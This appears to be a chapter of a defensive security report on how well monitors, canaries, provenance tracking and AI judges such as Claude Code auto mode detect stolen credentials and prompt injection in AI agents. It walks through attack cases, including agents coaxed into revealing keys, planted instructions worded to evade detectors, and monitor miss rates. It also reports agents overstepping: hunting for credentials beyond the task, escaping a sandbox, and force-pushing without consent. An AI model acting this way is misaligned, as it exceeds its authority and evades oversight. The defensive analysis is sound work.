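The theft of an API key from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, shows how a variable workload can hide abuse. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, which held a key for METR's account with a model developer. A bug in the server's software had silently switched off the login check. An attacker asked an agent for the key, and the agent revealed it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, or nearly $29,000 a day.

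High usage was the obvious sign, but METR regularly runs large experiments and was used to seeing it, along with strange rate-limit errors. Only some users could see data on rate-limited requests in its dashboard. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and the key had no spending limit. Staff eventually realised that the increase didn't come from any evaluation and traced it to the server. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, removed some noisy alerts and started monitoring for unusual use of keys.

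If the attacker used the key from another machine, the model developer could also have noticed a new network address. Okta's *signing in without actually signing in* says that some AI providers detect account abuse, log out the affected users and remove their payment cards.

The same signal is much clearer against a small baseline. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico who usually spent $180 a month on AI services. In February, someone allegedly stole their key and ran up about $82,000 in charges in two days, or about $41,000 a day compared with the usual $6. A simple monitor can detect such a jump, but someone has to be watching, and a monthly bill comes far too late. A hard spending cap would have limited the charges even if no one was watching.

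### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful uses are rare. Suppose programs use a company's credentials one million times and 100 of those uses are malicious. The monitor detects 90% of the malicious uses and has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate ones:

- true alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90
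- false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are true = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

About one alarm in 112 is real, so about 99% of alarms are false, even though the monitor classifies 99% of all credential uses correctly.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. In its example, a system produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even a detector that catches all 20 can flag no more than about one in 100,000 legitimate records if two thirds of its alarms are to be true. The company in the example above would need a false-positive rate of about one in 11,000 for half its alarms to be true.

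The busy agent from earlier sections makes a million calls in just over ten days. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its calls would trigger 40 false alarms an hour. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need four people on duty day and night for this one agent.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all 100 malicious uses, the share of true alarms would rise only to 1%. A second check on the flagged uses helps far more. With the same error rates, and errors independent of the first check's, it would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because both checks can flag a new kind of task as abnormal.

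Alarms are also easier to notice when they cluster. If all 100 malicious uses came from one stolen key in one afternoon, investigators would see 90 alarms together instead of scattered among 10,000, but a thief who makes one call a day doesn't produce such a cluster.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential avoids most of the base-rate problem because it has no legitimate use. A company might create an AWS key without any permissions, leave it in a configuration file and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Occasional false alarms are still possible, because an engineer may try the key out of curiosity or a security scanner may test whether it still works. An agent that tries every key it finds would also set off the alarm, but the company would probably want to know about that.

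A canary hidden in a file raises an alarm only when someone uses it, since ordinary files don't report who has read them. A GitGuardian test shows how much this matters. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли*, reports that the company gave an ARTEX agent running on Claude Sonnet a simulated GitHub repository with nine fake secrets. In nine of 15 runs, which used five different prompts, the agent started looking for secrets and found eight each time. It missed one in an old version that no longer belonged to any branch of the repository.

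GitGuardian gives its own account in *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article it sponsored on Help Net Security. The article adds that the agent began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. The agent found an AWS key that the next change to the code had removed. But the model refused to use any of the secrets. If all nine had been canaries, the agent would have read eight and set off no alarms. GitGuardian's result is good evidence that agents find planted credentials, but it doesn't show how often they set off the alarm.

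A company can detect when someone reads a decoy credential by storing it somewhere that logs reads. For example, it can put a fake password in its secret store and set an alarm for any request to retrieve it. Some stores leave read logging off by default, so the company may need to turn it on. If an attacker copies a repository and searches it on their own machine, the company can detect this search only if the attacker tries to use a credential.

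Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports a test of canaries, or decoys. Tracebit, which sells canaries, gave agents limited access to a replica of an AWS environment containing nine of them. The agents ran on AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX, with six different models. They touched a canary in all 59 runs. The median time to the first touch was under five minutes for five of the models and 12 minutes 36 seconds for the sixth, GPT-6 Astra.

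The agents reached an objective in 11 of the 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 without the traps. Detection didn't cause this drop. The traps also contained misleading text, such as a fake security report that described vulnerable resources as decoys. Tracebit contrasts its single clear alert with 240 log events, but those events come from a separate intrusion that Google investigated. The published results also don't include how often a company's own staff or agents would touch the decoys, which determines the false-positive rate.

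The NCSC also recommends canaries, and advises putting them where no legitimate user would go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. That is harder with agents, because an agent with a shell may look almost anywhere. Canaries also don't detect a thief who takes only the real key. METR's attacker asked an agent for its key and got a working one, so a decoy elsewhere on the network would not have detected the theft.

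### Five minutes from search to theft

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for applications' leaked secrets and then acted as those applications inside the victims' systems. In one case, an agent began taking data from Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store, five minutes after the search started. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was a single case, not an average.

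Accounts differ on which tool the attackers used in that case, though this matters less here than the timing. GitGuardian's article presents the case as part of the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

The victim had two chances to notice the attack. First, the agent signed in as an application, probably from an address the application had never used. Then a batch of its requests to Key Vault failed because they specified the wrong interface version, and the agent corrected the version and succeeded about 28 seconds later. An application that has worked for months would rarely make that mistake, so the errors were a useful signal, but 28 seconds is too short for a person to respond. GitGuardian doesn't report when the victim noticed. The victim may not have had a record of the requests, since Microsoft's incident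 responders warn that attacks on Key Vault often leave little evidence unless detailed logging is on.

Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites a slower but still fast case from Google, in which attackers went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. The article also describes an accidental breach of WorkOS, a developer tools company, in which a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from an internal sales application. WorkOS acknowledged that it was slow to detect the unauthorised requests, although ARTEX doesn't conceal its activity.

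### When the network address looks right

When attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift in August 2025, many victims didn't notice that the requests were no longer coming from Drift. Drift was a sales chatbot that customers connected to their Salesforce accounts, which held their customer records. According to Google's threat intelligence team, the attackers used the tokens from 8 to at least 18 August to export data from many of those accounts. The requests came from addresses and programs that Drift didn't normally use, and the exports were unusually large.

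On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, 12 days after the first known misuse. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, said it learned of the problem from them on 23 August. Okta said attackers also tried a token for its account but failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. The connecting address could therefore reveal misuse, and at least one customer was already using it to block stolen tokens without relying on an alarm.

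A thief inside the approved network can get past such a rule. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* summarises one such case, which Google reported in September 2026. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents there to collect credentials from other organisations, so the requests came from the victim's legitimate addresses. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours and obtained thousands of credentials.

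The organisations that received the traffic saw it coming from a real company, which wouldn't appear on a list of known malicious addresses. They could still have noticed that this company didn't usually contact them. The victim that hosted the agents was better placed to detect the attack, because it could have seen new programs start and make many outgoing connections. Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, observed the agents, though the summary doesn't specify how soon. If the attacker had also used the host's own credentials, the address would have matched the baselines for those credentials exactly.

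### Detection is only the first delay

An alarm does nothing until someone or something acts on it. The time available to a thief is

time to detect + time to decide + time to revoke.

Detecting a problem and revoking the credential can each take a long time. METR revoked the researcher's access as soon as it discovered the misuse, but the misuse had already gone on for three weeks. LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked months after staff had noticed the leak. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* cites a finding by the security team Unit 42 that stolen AI keys can be in use within minutes. In one of that team's cases, the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them.

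Staff often hesitate to revoke a key because doing so can break whatever depends on it. GitGuardian advises companies to know which applications use each credential, so that they can replace it without an outage. It also recommends automatic revocation, since waiting for a weekly maintenance window is too slow to stop an attack that takes minutes.

Revoking the stolen credential may not be enough. METR's attacker had added a second key that gave continued access to the server, so METR stopped the server as well as replacing its credentials. In some of the ARTEX attacks, the intruders gave an application new credentials and an administrator's role, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*. Deleting the secret that a thief used to get access tokens may also leave those tokens working until they expire.

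The response to a five-minute attack has to be automatic, and the base rate determines which alarms can trigger it. If the company suspended a credential after every baseline alarm, the busy agent would stop 40 times an hour for no reason. Canary alarms are rare and precise enough to justify suspending whichever identity touched the decoy. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction to try a canary, which would get the agent that followed it suspended. In most companies, that would still be better than letting an agent continue to work for an attacker. Baseline alarms are better suited to a milder response, such as slowing the agent down or asking a person to approve its next large request.

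### Theft changes the caller and injection doesn't

When someone steals a credential, a different program starts using it, usually on a different machine. Network addresses therefore often help detect theft, and a sender-constrained token can block the thief without any statistical analysis. After a prompt injection, the same agent uses the same credential from the same machine, so the network address, the strongest part of the baseline, looks normal.

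METR's case involved both kinds of misuse. The attacker first got an agent to reveal its key, which required no stolen credential, and then used the key directly. A monitor that checked only for new callers could not have detected the attack before the second step.

Monitoring can still detect an injected agent when it is unusually active. Tracebit mentions an intrusion in which an ARTEX agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 employees. Few companies would have a rule against that, but a baseline for volume would catch it, whether the agent was an outsider's or the company's own acting on planted text. In case B, though, the attacker can reach just as many people with a single post to the announcements channel, which looks like another reminder in the monitor's data.

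## Why injected calls can look legitimate, and what tracing their origin adds

A prompt injection doesn't change the caller, so a monitor has to find something wrong with the call itself, and some injected calls have nothing detectably wrong with them.

### Two histories, one call

Suppose that on Monday Maria asks the Slack agent to tell everyone that the office closes at three on Friday, and the agent posts that sentence in the announcements channel. On Tuesday she asks only for the weekly summary, but one of the documents the agent reads contains a planted instruction to post the same sentence in the same channel, and the agent obeys. The two calls have the same credential, operation, resource and text, and differ only in their date.

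A monitor that receives only the call has to treat both calls the same way. It can allow them and miss the injection, or block them and stop Maria's notice too. Deciding at random doesn't help, since a monitor that blocks 30% of such calls has a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 70%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a broader argument of this kind, which they call informal. An outsider can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. In their example, someone emails to request a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that can't check the claim will either pay some fraudulent refunds or refuse some genuine ones.

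### How much any monitor must miss

Legitimate and injected calls usually overlap only in part, and the size of the overlap limits how well any monitor can tell them apart. Total variation distance, D, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, it is the largest difference, for any set of possible observations, between the set's probability in legitimate use and its probability after an injection. D is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap.

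A monitor amounts to a set B of observations that it blocks, so

- false-positive rate = probability of B in legitimate use
- 1 − false-negative rate = probability of B after an injection

These two probabilities can differ by at most D. Therefore (1 − false-negative rate) − false-positive rate ≤ D, which rearranges to

false-positive rate + false-negative rate ≥ 1 − D.

The bound also holds for a monitor that decides partly at random, because such a monitor is a mixture of these sets. If D is 0.4 and the company accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, any monitor using the same observations misses at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.01 = 59% of injected calls.

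The actual miss rate can be much higher than the bound. Suppose 10% of legitimate summaries and 50% of injected ones mention an amount of money, and nothing else distinguishes them. D is then 0.4. A monitor that blocks every summary mentioning an amount has a false-positive rate of 10% and misses half the injected ones, which equals the bound. To lower the false-positive rate to 1%, it would have to let through nine in ten of the summaries that mention an amount, and would then miss 95% of the injected ones.

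The attacker also influences D because he writes the planted text. If he asked for the budget in words ("about half of it is gone"), the injected posts would look more like ordinary ones.

Extra information can't reduce D, since a monitor is free to ignore it. Whether it increases D depends on what the information is.

### Reading the planted text

A detector can also search the document that the agent read for planted instructions, but this works poorly when the instruction sounds harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three detectors gave near-zero scores, between 0.003 and 0.070, to a mildly worded instruction inside an ordinary document. One of them scored the instruction 0.523 when it appeared alone, but only 0.070 when it was embedded in a document, as it would be in an attack.

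The wording of an injected request also affects whether a model acts on it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) planted requests to delete files in an agent's stored memory. GPT-5.5 never complied when the request had capitalised override markers, but complied in 84% of 150 trials when the request calmly described routine maintenance.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, which nobody could verify from the email alone. The other said only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

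In another test, the user had asked only for a summary, so any reply to the emails was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim of authority made little difference. Mostly, the models failed to compare the reply with the user's request.

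### A definition of authorisation that includes the context

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, make that comparison part of the definition of a secure action. They judge each action against its context, which consists of the user's request, the actions and results so far, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the list of authenticated sources, and a record of which sources may pass data to which others. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

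- **Task alignment:** the user's request is permissible, and the agent's actions so far have served it.
- **Action alignment:** this action serves it too.
- **Source authorisation:** the instructions behind the action came from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation:** every source of the data in the call may pass data to every destination.

Monday's and Tuesday's notices now differ because announcing the closing time serves Monday's request but not Tuesday's. The fake login link in case B fails action alignment in the same way. Case C is harder because posting a summary does serve the request. It fails data isolation if someone has recorded that budget data may not go to a channel the contractor reads.

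The conditions also cover credential mistakes that involve no attacker. An agent that finds an API key in test code and later puts it into a production system breaks data isolation. Siu and colleagues point out that current benchmarks usually clear the agent's memory between tasks, so they can't reveal this kind of error.

A strict rule about sources would forbid too much. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to obey "bake at 350°F", although the website isn't an authenticated source. Siu and colleagues therefore allow an unauthenticated source to prompt an action that serves the task. In outline, their formula is:

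secure = task aligned AND action aligned AND (all sources authenticated OR action aligned) AND data isolated

Because of the exception, the source of an instruction never changes the formula's result. The formula already requires action alignment, so the part in brackets is always true when it matters. This contradicts one of the paper's own examples, in which a recipe website tells the agent which payment card to use. The example is classed as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, but the formula would allow it. A working version would need to separate details that an outsider may supply, such as an oven temperature, from choices that only the user may make, such as which card or credential to use.

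Siu and colleagues also assume ideal procedures for finding the text that caused an action, tracing that text to its source and judging whether the action serves the request. They acknowledge that real systems can only approximate these procedures. Another AI model usually does the judging, and it makes errors. Finding the text that caused a neural network's output is an unsolved research problem.

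### Finding the source of an instruction or a value

Surapani and colleagues propose keeping a record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from, and consulting both at every call. The second record is hard to produce for an agent.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that requires the agent's model to name the source of every argument in a tool call. The system adds fields for these answers to each tool's definition and removes them before the tool runs. This is easy to add to an existing agent, but the answers may be unreliable because the model may just have followed an attacker's instructions.

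*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes testing the content instead. The test separates a document or tool result from the user's goal and checks whether it would still prompt a model to make a particular call. A positive result leads to a review of the agent's later calls rather than an automatic refusal, because legitimate third-party instructions also prompt actions.

The surrounding program can also label each value with its source and pass the label on to anything derived from it. In an ordinary agent, these labels soon become useless because everything the model has read could have affected its next output. After one untrusted document, every later call is labeled untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that a tool which requires trusted input would then refuse every call from that agent. Labels are useful only if the part of the system that chooses the calls never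 reads the untrusted text.

### CaMeL on the Slack task

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates those parts. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. One model, the planner, turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. For the Slack task, the program might be:

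```
docs = read_documents("project", "this week")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise progress", docs)
post_message("#project", summary)
```

The task then runs as follows:

1. The planner gets Maria's request and the list of tools, but none of the documents. It writes the program.
2. An interpreter runs the first line. It labels the documents with their sources and with the people who may read them.
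3. The quarantined model reads the documents and writes the summary, which gets the documents' labels. Planted text can change the summary, but it can't add a call to the program.
4. Before the post, the interpreter runs a policy on the arguments and their labels. The policy might require that the channel's name came from the user's request and that everyone in the channel may read the text.
5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter makes it. Otherwise it refuses and gives the reason.

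Case A fails because no line of the program reads the Slack token or sends it anywhere. Case B fails because the planner chose the only channel before anyone opened the documents. The contractor can still control what the summary contains, so he could claim that a late project is on time or put his fake login link in the project channel. A policy banning untrusted text from the post would prevent this, but it would also block the summary.

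In case C, the program never opens the budget, so there are no figures to leak. If Maria asks to compare progress with the budget, the quarantined model has to read both, and the summary inherits the budget's stricter list of readers. The contractor isn't on that list, so the policy blocks the post. It would block the post even if nobody had planted anything, which means the label prevents the leak but also stops Maria's task from being completed.

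Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack work, with no attacks present. CaMeL completed 49 of the tasks, including only 6 of the 21 in Slack. Some failures weren't due to security. In 22 tasks, the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted, which would probably happen less often with a stronger model. But in 17 tasks, both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it blocked a harmless program, so false positives affected at least 17.5% of the legitimate tasks.

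In one example, the planner writes a program that reads a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in the messages, and sends him a note. The sample policy requires a trusted recipient, but the address came from messages that anyone in the channel could have written. The policy therefore blocks the note, even though the user may have wanted it sent to that address.

Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before anyone isolates a computer from the network, and it can send a program that breaks a rule back to the planner for repair. It reproduced 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. The rest depend on facts available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file.

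### Checking sources without hiding the documents

Several newer systems let the acting model read everything and check where the arguments in its tool calls came from. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) presents one called AuthGraph. A separate planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It specifies which calls the task needs and which tool each important argument may come from. A checker then compares the agent's actual calls with the planner's specification.

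In the AuthGraph example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has planted a fake flight code in a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book a flight with it. Booking a flight is part of the task, and the code has the right format, so a rule about tools or formats would let the call through. AuthGraph allows only codes that appear in the flight search results. It blocks the booking because the fake code isn't in them.

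In its developers' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the rate fell from 39% to 2%, but the agent completed only 51% of tasks. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, they report a utility score of 0.69 for AuthGraph and 0.48 for CaMeL. These models are old, and AuthGraph's developers chose the comparison, but CaMeL's score is close to the 49 of 97 that Nikolaou and colleagues found with a different model.

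Other defences also stop agents from completing many tasks. Wang and colleagues report task completion of about 25% for FIDES, a system that hides untrusted data from the planner and gives formal guarantees. Siu and colleagues cite AgentDojo results in which an injection detector reduced successful attacks by 86%, but also reduced task completion from 69.0% to 41.5%.

AuthGraph's better balance is partly due to Wang and colleagues excluding attacks that only change text, tasks in which the user tells the agent to do what an email says, and attacks that poison the correct source. If the attacker had put his flight code in the flight results, AuthGraph would have accepted it. In the Slack task, AuthGraph should stop case B, because the announcements channel isn't in Maria's request. It probably wouldn't stop case C when the budget is a proper source for the summary.

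Tracing is also harder when a model rewrites the data. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a monitor that searches the arguments of each call for protected values and for derived values that its developers registered in advance. It does not catch arbitrary paraphrases, so it might detect the budget total as a number but miss "about half of it is gone". An agent with a shell can also copy data through files and other programs. *Tether* (2026) tracks these flows by recording which processes read or write each file and where they send data over the network.

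### Withdrawing tools and approving exact calls

A simpler defence removes the agent's dangerous tools before it reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this defence for agents that follow a fixed plan. It compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

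This partly answers the problem of identical calls. Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who plants the instruction "send your calendar" gets only what he could have had by asking for a meeting, so it doesn't matter that a monitor can't tell the two calls apart. If he also got a password reset code, that would be a leak, because no genuine request would produce one. Dongol considers only leaks, so his definition doesn't cover Tuesday's false notice about the office, which discloses no secret.

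He proves that an agent is secure in this sense if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. The proof, which he checked by computer, assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the model's choice of when to obey an injection doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers, and that the attacker can't observe timing. The agent must lose the tools no later than the first untrusted document, because otherwise it can send out a secret in the meantime.

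The Slack agent can't work this way because it has to post after it reads. Dongol's definition doesn't measure that loss, since the imaginary agent loses the same tools. He notes that a monitor that denies every call counts as secure under the definition.

Approval lets the agent keep its tool, but the protection depends on what Maria approves. If she approves "the next post", an injected call can use up her approval and send the attacker's text. Approving the exact channel and wording prevents this, because the agent can send only that. In case C the budget figures would then go out only if she had approved a text that contained them. Exact approval can still reveal a little, because an attacker who knows precisely when each message arrives can sometimes work out whether a secret matches the approved text.

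### Signed instructions

Cryptography can establish the source of an instruction more firmly than a label in the model's input can. Leong tested two such defences on an agent that had a file-deletion tool and a memory in which an attacker could plant records. One discards any record without a valid keyed hash before the model reads it. The other refuses high-risk calls that lack a valid token from the surrounding program.

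With both active, Leong tested four models against three ways of delivering the attack, running each combination 150 times. None of the 12 combinations produced an unauthorised deletion, which puts the rate in each below about 2.5% with 95% confidence. Between 99.3% and 100% of authorised deletions still went through. Leong's revised version of October 2026, which withdraws several claims from the August original, explains that the zeros follow from the checks themselves, because the model never receives an unsigned record and can't run the tool without a token. The zeros show that the code works, but they don't measure how well the models resist the attack.

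A valid hash proves which program signed a record, but not that the instructions in it should be followed. If a trusted program imports customers' emails and signs each one, it also signs any instructions planted in them. The importer is then another confused deputy. Leong tested this in a sandbox where the surrounding program already held a token for deleting files in one folder. Signed records with hostile instructions led to deletions in that folder in 31 of 42 trials.

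The token did limit the damage. In other trials the models tried 83 times to delete files outside the folder, and the check blocked every attempt. In 34 of those attempts, the models used a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed them.

In the Slack task, a company could discard every document that an employee hadn't signed, but then the summary would omit the contractor's work. Signatures work much better for channels that should carry only instructions, such as a queue of approved jobs, than for material that the agent must read but not obey.

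### Vague requests and borrowed instructions

All these methods depend on knowing what the user authorised, which users often don't spell out. If Maria writes "keep people posted on the project", a planner could reasonably include the announcements channel. Case B would then be within the plan, and a record of sources would trace the permission to Maria. A narrower reading of her request would stop the attack but might also omit a post she wanted.

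Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were more likely to accept requests outside their task when they had no earlier exchanges with the user. When one message contained two requests, agents treated permission for one as permission for the other in up to 65% of cases. The researchers also built an automated attacker that varied the claimed sender, the claimed permission and the reason for the request. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, compared with less than 1% for fixed attacks.

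Sometimes the user deliberately tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. If Maria says "follow the steps in the launch checklist", the planner can't list the steps before someone reads the checklist, and she has authorised the checklist's instructions. A step that the contractor added looks like any other. A finer record of sources could help if the document system stores who wrote each line, because the program could then accept the lines that employees wrote and ask Maria about the rest. She could also limit the checklist in advance to certain tools and channels, so that an added step could do less harm.

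A document can also contain a fact that the agent needs to act properly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to strict isolation because it would make an agent ignore the department head's approval of a refund even when the approval was real. The agent could look up the approval in the company's expenses system, which the email's sender can't write to. Genuine and false claims would then produce different observations, which increases D. This is consistent with their argument, which concerns agents that lack such evidence. However, the lookup works only where a record exists. In another of their examples, an email urges the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday, and few companies would have a record of the client's wait.

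## How well AI judges separate authorised from unauthorised actions

Checking whether a user authorised a call means comparing the call with the user's request, and no person could do that thousands of times an hour. Some companies now use a second language model as a judge, which reads the user's request and the agent's next action and decides whether the request covers the action. The judge with the most published test results is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Since version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

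### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes what happens to each tool call:

1. If the tool can only read, for example by opening a file or searching text, the call goes ahead without the judge. So do calls that match the user's own narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because almost anything could then skip the judge.
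2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, since the developer can review them later in version control.
3. All other calls go to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. In the first stage, the judge answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is to allow the call, it runs. Otherwise the judge gets the same input again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.
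5. If the judge blocks the call, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Anthropic calls this credential exploration. The judge should block it because those tokens may be meant for a different task.

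The example apparently depends on the agent using shell commands. If the agent searched the project's files with Claude Code's own search tool, the search would skip the judge under step 1, and the judge could not intervene until the agent tried to use a token it had found.

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the judge to make a bad decision, and the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate detector scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. In Anthropic's tests, the judge did worse on overeager actions when it received everything. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly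 asked for.

The judge reads the user's messages, so it could tell apart the two identical notices about the office closing. It also has the information it needs in case B, where Maria asked for a post in the project channel and the call names the announcements channel. Case C is harder because the judge sees the budget figures in the post but not the document they came from, so it may be unable to tell that they are confidential. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

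The main agent's instructions to a sub-agent look like user messages to a judge inside the sub-agent, so everything in them seems authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instructions when the main agent hands them over, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions.

| Actions | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
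|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage allows about 810 more of the 10,000 ordinary calls, but it also allows about five more of the 52 overeager ones.

The 17% figure is only nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample may also make the judge look more accurate than it is. Anthropic collected actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a judge to detect.

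Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.4%, most blocks could be mistakes if overeager actions are rare. Mistaken blocks matter less here than false alarms that a person has to investigate, because a wrongly blocked agent usually tries something else. In a long session, however, an agent would collect 20 mistaken blocks in about 5,000 legitimate calls and then stop, even if it had done nothing wrong.

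In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the earlier history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the judge treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as approval for the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

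Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents often treated permission for one request as permission for another in the same message. In the Slack task, a judge could likewise take Maria's approval of one post in the announcements channel as consent to an injected post an hour later. Counting the uses of each approval would prevent this, but only for recorded approvals.

Some models can tell authorised from unauthorised actions when the permission is written down clearly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrail models, which classify actions as acceptable or not, on pairs of cases with the same operation but different authorisation. In one set of 24 pairs, Qwen3.5-9B classified both cases correctly in only four pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23. This suggests that much of the judge's difficulty comes from people giving permission vaguely.

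### People approving the same commands

Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative, which for most users is approving each command themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

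Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

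The study has several weaknesses, but the gap is too large for them to explain. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and might have read more carefully if the command had threatened their own work. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in this study, which matters because a judge that blocks more commands overall will also catch more harmful ones.

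The testers caught just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands it blocked. Commands that were hard for the judge seem to have been hard for people too. Adding these testers as a second check after the judge would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful expert might do much better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

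Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another model graded the harm.

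### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which changed the judge, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. For shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

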